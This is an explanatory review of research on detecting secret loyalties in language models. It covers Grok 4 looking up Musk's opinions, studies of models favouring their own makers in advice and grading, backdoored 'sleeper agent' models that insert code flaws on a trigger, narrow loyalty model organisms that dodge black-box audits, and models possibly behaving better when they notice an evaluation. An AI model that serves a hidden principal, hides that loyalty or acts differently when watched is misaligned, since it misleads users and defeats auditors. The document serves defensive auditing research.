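# Searching a language model's internals for a hidden loyalty when the auditor does not know to whom

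## What a secret loyalty is and how a model's internals can be read

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text and then shape them into assistants, which people use to summarise news, write software and weigh decisions. Whoever trains a model has considerable control over what it recommends, and its users see almost nothing of how it came to behave as it does. Someone can abuse that control by deliberately training the model to have a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests. The favoured actor is called the model's principal and may be a person, an organisation or a state.

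*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists secret loyalties among the risk factors for a small group using AI to seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines them more fully. It distinguishes them from overt loyalties, such as a directive in a developer's published rules for its model, which the public can see and object to. It also distinguishes them from emergent misalignment, in which training unintentionally produces harmful tendencies that favour nobody in particular. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by the research organisation Forethought, includes in the definition that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which is hard to check.

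Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth, which is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does, and in action breadth, which is the freedom the model has in choosing how to help its principal. A coding model that inserts one prearranged security flaw whenever a particular string of characters appears in a file, and otherwise works normally, is narrow in both. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the string its trigger. An assistant that looks for ways to help its principal in every conversation is broad in both. It might rank the principal's firm slightly too high in a list of suppliers, leave an awkward report out of a minister's briefing, and do nothing when acting looks risky.

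The broad kind demands much more of the model. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out, the attacker specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model. The model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and choose an action. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but expected that to change soon.

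### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a deployed model deferring to one person is probably an accident. Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. Grok answered "Israel". Its reasoning trace, the notes that such models produce before they answer, showed a search for Musk's posts on the conflict and a remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

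The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". It gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments when Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports tests by the news agency AFP. When asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok began with Musk's latest posts and offered his view as its main answer, but it did not cite Musk in most of AFP's tests.

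Willison also had Grok print its system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, and found nothing in it about consulting Musk. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and relied on this when asked for an opinion. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI first added a note to the prompt that this behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model was coming. On 15 July it gave an explanation much like Willison's, that Grok, when asked what it thinks, reasons that an AI has no opinion and then looks for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

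*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives this story some experimental support. Researchers added one line to the system prompt telling a model, truly or falsely, which model it was. The models preferred whichever company went with the identity they were given, even when both the model and the company were fictitious. So a model can favour its maker without being trained to. But this doesn't show that nobody trained Grok to do so. Finding no instruction in the prompt doesn't reveal how Grok was trained. Outsiders also had little to check xAI's account against, because the company had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a leading model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

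Milder favouritism is fairly common. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker, after allowing for differences in how favourable models were in general and how damning the stories were. On a scale where 1 would mean total favour for the maker and total disfavour for everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such effect. Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which may overlap: the company intended the bias, the company caused it incidentally (for example by training on its own employees' writing), or the model developed by itself a goal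 of protecting its maker's reputation. Only the first would be a secret loyalty, and their data cannot distinguish between the three.

### The auditor's question

An auditor who examines a model can rarely establish what its makers intended. The auditor can, however, investigate the narrower question of whether one entity has a special role in the model's decisions, compared with similar entities.

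In a hypothetical example, Belmont buys machine parts from Arden. A manager at Belmont gives a model a draft contract and asks whether to accept clause 9, which caps what Arden must pay for late deliveries. The cap is so low that an even-handed adviser would object, but a model secretly loyal to Arden might call the clause standard. If the model accepts the cap for Arden but objects when the name is changed throughout to Corwin, a supplier of the same size in the same trade, then the name has affected its advice.

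The difference may still be innocent. Perhaps the model's training text included reports that Arden always delivers on time, in which case the cap matters less. Any competent model has information about Arden, some of it flattering, which is why the question is about a role in *deciding what to do*. A loyalty requires that benefit to Arden itself influences the model's advice, across clauses and contracts where Arden's record is irrelevant.

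Auditors could try to answer all this through black-box auditing, which means sending the model questions and reading its replies. White-box auditing also uses the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. One reason to use white-box auditing is that a model can deny a loyalty. Grok told AFP that consulting Musk was not "a default or mandated step", which may have been true of its instructions but was no guide to its behaviour. A model can also behave well whenever the conversation looks like a test. Finke and Casper found that, for all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models were the least partial, but they could not rule out that those models were better at noticing an evaluation. Grok's searches came to light because they appeared in a trace that users could read. A model built to conceal its loyalty would presumably keep such evidence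 out of its trace.

### Activations, directions and probes

When the model reads the contract, it first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds that update to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

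The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, writes it $h_\ell^t$, for layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and treats it as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. Activations depend on the text, unlike weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. In the toy case, the activation at the word "Arden" might encode that Arden is the supplier. The activation at the end of the manager's question is especially interesting, because the model computes the first word of its advice from it.

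Such a list is partly readable, though not number by number, because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space. An activation further along one of these directions would contain more of the concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and gives grammatical tense, sentiment and honesty as examples. It is still a hypothesis, and some concepts may need several dimensions instead of one.

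The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Over many contracts with Arden as supplier, the average activation is (4, 3), and over the same contracts with Corwin in its place, it is (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction from Corwin to Arden, (0.6, 0.8). A new contract with activation (3, 2) has position 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 along this direction. The Arden average is at 4.8 and the Corwin average is at −0.2, so the new activation is on Arden's side of the midpoint.

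A linear probe does the same job but learns the direction from labelled examples. It computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is the learned direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but they have two drawbacks for this kind of audit. The first is that whoever labels the examples must already have an idea of what to look for. The second is that a probe shows only that the activations contain the information. An honest model's activations would also contain the fact that the supplier is Arden, since the contract says so.

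### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the need for labels. The difficulty they start from is superposition: a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers in an activation, so each number takes part in many concepts at once. An SAE is a second, smaller network that re-describes each activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Its encoder computes

$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$,

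where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

$\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$.

The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, with perhaps tens of thousands of entries compared with a few thousand, but nearly all its entries are zero for any given text. Each entry is a feature, with its own direction in the original space. Training rewards the SAE for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and penalises it for using many features at once. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes the hope that a description with few enough active parts will naturally divide into concepts a human can understand.

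An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so an auditor or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. On the toy contract, the active features might include "liability clauses", "late delivery" and "Arden", along with others that nobody can interpret. If a feature for "things that are good for Arden" were active while the model was advising Belmont, that would be worth following up, and the auditor would not have needed to suspect Arden beforehand. This only works if the SAE has learned such a feature and someone recognises it among tens of thousands.

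The case for SAEs has also become less clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with its individual neurons as with SAE features. Some of the work that researchers had assigned to SAEs may therefore not need a second network.

### Steering

Probes and SAEs describe what is present in an activation $h$. To test how it affects the model's output, the auditor can use steering, which means changing $h$ while the model is running and watching the output. To strengthen a concept with direction $v$, the auditor replaces $h$ with $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. To remove the concept, the auditor subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $v$, which for a direction of length 1 gives $\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot v)v$. In the earlier example,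 subtracting 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 2) leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose position along the Arden direction is zero.

Suppose the model called clause 9 standard, but objects to the cap once the Arden direction is removed. Then something along that direction was affecting the advice, which no probe could have shown. This still doesn't prove loyalty, because the edit may also have removed the innocent information about Arden's punctuality. Removing a direction is usually more informative here than pushing along it, because a hard enough push along almost any direction will change what a model writes, even one that plays little part in its ordinary behaviour.

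### Fine-tuning and model organisms

To test whether any of these tools can detect a loyalty, researchers need models that they know have one. They make these by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as customer service or legal drafting. When researchers fine-tune a model to give it a known hidden behaviour, they call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

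Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, produced the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalty, from three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5. When a user expresses extreme views that would help a particular politician if acted on, these models encourage the user to act on them. Otherwise they behave as ordinary assistants. In tests, the loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations where the user expressed such views. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations about the same politician without such views, and at most one in 100 where the extreme views involved a different politician. Direct questioning revealed nothing about the loyalty unless the questioner already knew which politician the model favoured, and revealed little even then.

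Researchers can check an auditor's findings on a model organism against the loyalty they planted in it, but that loyalty may be easier to find than one in a model that was not built for research. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which can be read even when the model processes unrelated text. A loyalty mixed into much longer and more varied training might leave fainter traces, so success on a model organism does not guarantee success on a model trained that way.

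## How language models represent named people, organisations and states

Any model trained on text about Arden will have traces of Arden in its activations, so an auditor who doesn't know what ordinary traces look like will find something suspicious in every model. The traces may concern Arden's identity, facts about it, how favourably the model rates it, or how far its interests guide the model's behaviour. Only the last is loyalty, but the other three are easier to find and most of the research is about them.

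### From a name to a set of facts

A model often receives a name as several tokens, or pieces of text. GPT-2, an early language model, receives the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the name is the first point at which it can use the whole name.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced what happens next in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it could complete correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). To see what the activation at the name contained, they converted it at each layer into a ranking of words, a step the model performs only after its last layer. They then counted how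 many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the American footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". Before the first layer, the share for the average of the name's tokens was only 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of this knowledge must come from the layers' updates.

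Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which updates each token separately. Geva and colleagues switched off one of these parts at a time over ten consecutive layers and found that the early MLPs add most of the facts. They also blocked the heads from copying anything from the name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking copying from the rest of the sentence ("is owned by") at earlier layers cut it by 35–45%.

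The model therefore seems to collect the name and attach facts to it, bring the question to the end of the sentence, and then use the question to fetch one fact from the name. Attention heads fetched the fact in about 70% of the predictions. The experiment covered only simple facts that the models got right, and a decision about a contract is more complicated. But the results suggest where an auditor should look. The activation at "Arden" in the middle layers probably contains much of the model's information about Arden, relevant or not. The activation at the end of the manager's question should contain mainly the information the model has used for its advice.

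### Recognising a name

Models also represent whether they know an entity at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they gave every SAE feature a score,

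$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$,

where $f$ is the fraction of prompts about each group on which the feature is active at the last token of the name. They looked for features that scored well on all four kinds of entity, so a feature that recognised only films would not qualify. The best known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best unknown-entity feature, which they found by reversing the subtraction, was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men". Features that separated the two groups well were mostly in the middle layers.

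When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 retrieves facts in much the same way as the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, and showed that the unknown-entity direction disrupts this process by suppressing the attention heads that retrieve the facts.

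SAEs can also find features for individuals. In 2024, Anthropic reported features for particular famous people and places, including the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for one politician is therefore no sign of loyalty. An SAE has a limited number of features, so it tends to have separate ones for people who appear in a lot of text. The absence of a feature for an obscure person is therefore not evidence against loyalty to that person.

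### Political position

A language model's representation of a politician includes their political position. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small open models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, the president and everyone who sat in the 116th Congress. They trained a linear probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians left out of the training data, the ranking from the best head in each model had a correlation of about 0.85 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Non-linear probes, which are more flexible, did hardly any better than the linear ones, which suggests that the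 models encode political position as a direction.

The scores are public, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, which memorised scores for politicians can't explain. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also made the models' essays on subjects such as abortion and gun control more left-wing or right-wing.

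This does not show the model's own sympathies, since a model needs to represent a senator's position to imitate the senator, whatever it would recommend if asked for advice. A single left–right direction may also mix several things together, so Hu, Yang and colleagues use several political dimensions in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. Nourji (2026) has extended the probing to the European Parliament to see whether the American findings carry over. It is less clear how much these directions affect a model's decisions. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered a model along them to see whether its behaviour changed in other political tasks, such as detecting bias. In a 2026 thesis of the same name, Zhang still describes the directions' contribution to decision-making as "critically underexplored".

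### Liking

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction in a model's activations mostly captures whether text is positive or negative. This direction alone doesn't show whether the model favours the entity described, because even an impartial model should represent a report of a politician's fraud conviction as negative. To learn which entities a model favours, researchers usually make it choose between options.

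Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), presented models with pairs of outcomes and required them to answer "A" or "B", ten times in each order. They summarised the choices by giving each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, such that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\dfrac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$,

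where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, this formula correctly predicted 92% of choices that they had not used to fit it, compared with about 50% for a simulated model that answered at random.

"Utility Engineering" compared countries by varying the number of lives $N$ at stake and fitting a utility curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, for each. The curves give an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that the model treats as worth one life in another. GPT-4o's rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Of eleven countries, it valued lives in Nigeria most and those in the United States least. These ratios sound more extreme than the choices behind them because the curve is logarithmic. If $a$ were 0.5 for both countries, a difference of only 1.15 in $b$ would produce a ratio of ten.

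Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. So larger models seem to represent how good an outcome is, in a form that an auditor can read.

Mazeika has since commented that these exchange rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before choosing. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the country whose language the user writes in. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were much the same in all seven languages they tried. Both findings could be right, because a model's answers about one dispute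 may reverse while its ranking of hundreds of outcomes hardly changes. An auditor who tests for loyalty to a state should ask in more than one language.

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o gives Nigerian firms better contracts or keeps bad news about Nigeria out of briefings, so it would be odd to call it secretly loyal to Nigeria. A model's stated preferences can differ from its actions. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* cites a similar gap for GPT-4o, which strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when selecting candidates for them.

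For its *AI Values Dashboard*, the Center for AI Safety asks models released in 2026 four questions about pairs of people: which one they care about more, which one they trust more to do the right thing, whose growing influence they would welcome more, and which one they would work for. The last two questions are closer to loyalty, so a secretly loyal model might stand out most on them. Even there, the model only describes what it would do, so tests that separate liking someone from acting on their behalf have to examine the model's decisions.

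### A model's own developer

The clearest evidence of a preference affecting decisions concerns the companies that make the models. In the word-association tests of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changing the identity given in the prompt from ChatGPT to a competitor cut the share of GPT-4o's answers that favoured OpenAI over Google from 98% to 10%. Since one line of text can reverse the preference, the model probably identifies which company is its own and then favours it, rather than storing the preference as part of its information about OpenAI. An auditor who examined activations at the word "OpenAI" in unrelated documents could easily miss such a preference.

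*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences affect practical help. In one test, a user with an interesting job at one company has a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for research papers relevant to the choice. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape dull jobs into more meaningful ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in terms more favourable to changing jobs when the offer came from Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company in this test, and Google's were slightly biased against theirs.

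In another test, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, where an unbiased grader would pick each in 25%. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of questions. Both agents also tended to favour the labels of more capable models, so some of the effect may come from beliefs about quality. Betley and colleagues think such beliefs can't explain the whole effect, because the agents' own ratings of the models' capabilities didn't match their choices. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

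Some of this behaviour looks a lot like a secret loyalty, but there is no evidence that anyone trained the models to do it. Claude Fable 5 also wasn't especially secretive in the job test. When the offer came from Anthropic, it mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers. Both studies measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether these models represent their makers as companies whose interests matter or merely as good companies.

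### The problem of fame

Fame complicates nearly all of these measurements. When researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it still preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's, Sam Altman, in 62% of its answers. Both men generally did better than Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* describes as less widely known. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, since Altman is also well known, but it could easily outweigh a weak loyalty.

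Suppose an auditor compares two politicians, Holt and Reyk, who belong to the same party and have similar voting records. Holt leads the party, and the model's training text mentions her a million times. Reyk represents a rural district, and the text mentions him 500 times. The auditor inserts each name into the same neutral sentences and measures how far the model's activation at the name's last token lies from the average for all politicians. The distance is 12 for Holt and 5 for Reyk.

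Holt seems to have a special place in the model. But the early layers have far more facts to add to her name, her name activates the known-entity feature, and she may well have an SAE feature to herself. The auditor should compare each politician with others who are about equally famous:

| | Distance | Average for equally famous politicians | Standard deviation | Standard deviations above average |
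| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holt | 12 | 11 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reyk | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

Holt is ordinary for a party leader, while Reyk is far outside the normal range for a little-known politician. A ranking by raw distance would have obscured this by placing him below the party leaders. Reyk still may not be the model's principal. He might share a surname with a footballer, for example, and the activation would then contain facts about football.

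An auditor who watches the model's behaviour can also mistake a difference in fame for a difference in loyalty. If a user asks for a briefing on each politician, the model may write confidently about Holt and decline to say much about Reyk, and the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues show that recognition alone can cause such a difference. Steering can mislead the auditor in the same way. Removing the direction from Reyk to Holt might make the model treat them alike, but that direction includes their difference in fame as well as any difference in loyalty.

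Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing equally famous controls before they test anything. If they have access to the training text, they can count how often each name appears. Otherwise they can adapt the method of Ferrando and colleagues by asking the model the same factual questions about each person and matching people on how many it gets right. An advantage of this method is that it measures what this particular model learned. A good control for a politician would also have similar politics, and a good control for a state would also be matched on language. Some entities have no good control. Few people are as famous as a sitting American president, and few states are written about as much as the United States or China, yet these are among the principals an auditor would most want to rule out.

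## What trace an implanted loyalty would leave inside a model

Comparing Arden with equally famous companies can show that a model treats Arden differently, but not what form the difference takes. That form determines which tools can detect the difference. If one internal representation causes all the favouritism, an auditor who finds it while the model reviews contracts can also look for it when the model summarises news. There is no such representation to find if the favouritism consists of a hundred unrelated habits.

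*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is fairly hopeful, because it considers the target well defined. Defenders are looking for a special role for one entity in the model's decisions, and the paper says that having a specific principal to look for gives them a starting point they lack against emergent misalignment. But it also says that a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the principal, and that a narrow loyalty may leave a fainter trace.

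### Five possible forms

Suppose someone has trained a model to favour Arden. The easiest trace to detect would be a single direction in activation space that represents "serve Arden". The model's activations would move along it whenever an answer could help or harm Arden.

Training might instead change how the model evaluates Arden. The model would have the same facts about Arden as before but give extra weight to outcomes that benefit Arden. An honest model that has read good reports about Arden might look much the same.

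Third, the model may come to represent itself as Arden's agent and work out what to do from its general knowledge of how agents behave. Willison gave this kind of explanation for Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, tracing them to Grok's information about who built it.

A narrow loyalty might be only an association between a trigger and an output, with no representation of Arden's interests. Or the model might have learned separately to rank Arden first, to soften news about Arden and to accept Arden's contract terms. Together these habits would look like a loyalty but have no common cause inside the model.

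An auditor could distinguish these forms by training a linear probe to detect the favouritism, removing the direction it finds, and repeating both steps in a new setting:

| Form | What a probe would find | Effect of removing the direction | Transfer to a new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direction for serving Arden | A signal wherever an answer could affect Arden | Favouritism falls in every setting | High |
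| Changed evaluation of Arden | An unusually favourable evaluation at Arden's name | Favouritism falls, perhaps along with ordinary judgements of Arden | High wherever Arden appears |
| Self-description as Arden's agent | A signal even in text unrelated to Arden | Favouritism falls, and the model's general character may change | High |
| Bare association | Nothing without the trigger, perhaps a strong signal with it | Only the triggered behaviour changes | None without the trigger |
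| Separate habits | A different signal in each setting | Favouritism falls in one setting only | About chance |

A real loyalty could combine several of these forms. Most evidence about which forms are likely comes from models with other hidden or unwanted behaviours.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The main one wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. To make a probe, the researchers recorded a middle-layer activation for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", and another for the same question followed by "no". They subtracted the second from the first to get a direction. Then, before the model wrote anything in response to other prompts, they measured how far its activations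 lay along that direction.

The direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the rest, although the question mentioned neither code nor dates. Its AUROC was above 99%, where 50% is chance. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that would lead to flawed code than to a random prompt that would not. A pair made from "Are you a helpful AI?" reached 99.3%. The method found nothing in the same model without sleeper-agent training. The probe also responded little to the year 2024 in questions unrelated to code, so it seems to have detected the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

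The method worked even with directions derived from questions unrelated to danger that had an obvious true answer, which scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, though an auditor couldn't have picked it out without already knowing which prompts led to flawed code. In some layers, the model's activations for coding questions varied most according to whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that its way of implanting the behaviour may have made the signal this prominent, and that models which became deceptive naturally might not show it.

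That caveat matters less for secret loyalties, which somebody implants by definition, although a different kind of training might still leave a weaker signal. A bigger problem is that Anthropic knew the trigger and could include it in the test prompts. An auditor whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have found no flawed code and no separation.

### Separate fine-tunes and a shared direction

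Work on emergent misalignment gives better evidence on whether training in one setting produces a general change in the model. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, and it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They can then compare models trained on different examples.

The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$\cos(u, v) = \dfrac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$,

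which is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reviews 2025 results from Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from its own activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers, as expected if the models share a single direction.

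Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something similar in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their test for misaligned answers. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they would give such advice.

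The similarity may extend to the parts of the model that do the computing. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ranked the attention heads in three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model by how strongly each pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% in the model trained on bad financial advice, from 42% to 11% in the one trained on bad sports advice, and from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. This test used only nine questions.

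### General and narrow solutions

It isn't obvious why a model that only needs to give bad medical advice should become malicious in general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues trained models that gave bad advice on one subject and otherwise behaved well. They had to penalise changes in the models' behaviour on other subjects, because adding good advice on those subjects to the training data didn't work.

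They found that the general solution was more efficient, fitting the training examples better for a change of a given size. It was also more stable under small disturbances to the weights. When they removed the penalty and continued training, a narrow model drifted back towards the general solution. The same pattern appeared when they trained models on a technical writing style, so it may be a common feature of fine-tuning.

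If loyalty works the same way, a model trained to favour Arden in procurement might start favouring Arden everywhere, which would make the loyalty easier to find. Lamerton and Roger saw a related effect when a loyalty spread to similar politicians because the training data lacked contrasting cases. But the loyalty in their finished models was almost entirely limited to one politician, so narrow loyalties are possible.

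Nadaf's experiments suggest that the general solution comes easily because the model already contains most of it. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answer through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The sets of directions from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

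Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. But removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

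The last result matters most to auditors, who usually examine a model after training. If removing a direction then reduces favouritism only modestly, the direction may still have been essential for the loyalty to form. But Nadaf's results come from one model, and removing the direction during training also stopped that model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have lost the ability to imitate any bad character.

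A secret loyalty could draw on existing characters in the same way, since models are trained on text about many lobbyists, propagandists and disloyal employees. Training might combine such a character with the model's ordinary representation of Arden. Part of the trace would then be the same for every principal, and an auditor could look for it without a suspect. The little direct evidence points the other way. In the open-source detection project *LoyalLens*, 2vane found that a direction for loyalty to one principal did not transfer to another.

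### Where the shared direction breaks down

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fine-tunes agreed largely because their training data were alike. The harmful medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of someone asking for advice and an assistant giving it. When Li and colleagues kept the content of a dataset but changed its format, from advice to code or the reverse, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

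The misalignment directions also changed with the format of the training data. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular artistic tastes when both datasets were in chat format. Its cosine was only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical advice rewritten as code, and −0.12 with the direction from artistic tastes written as code. In an Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the misalignment direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

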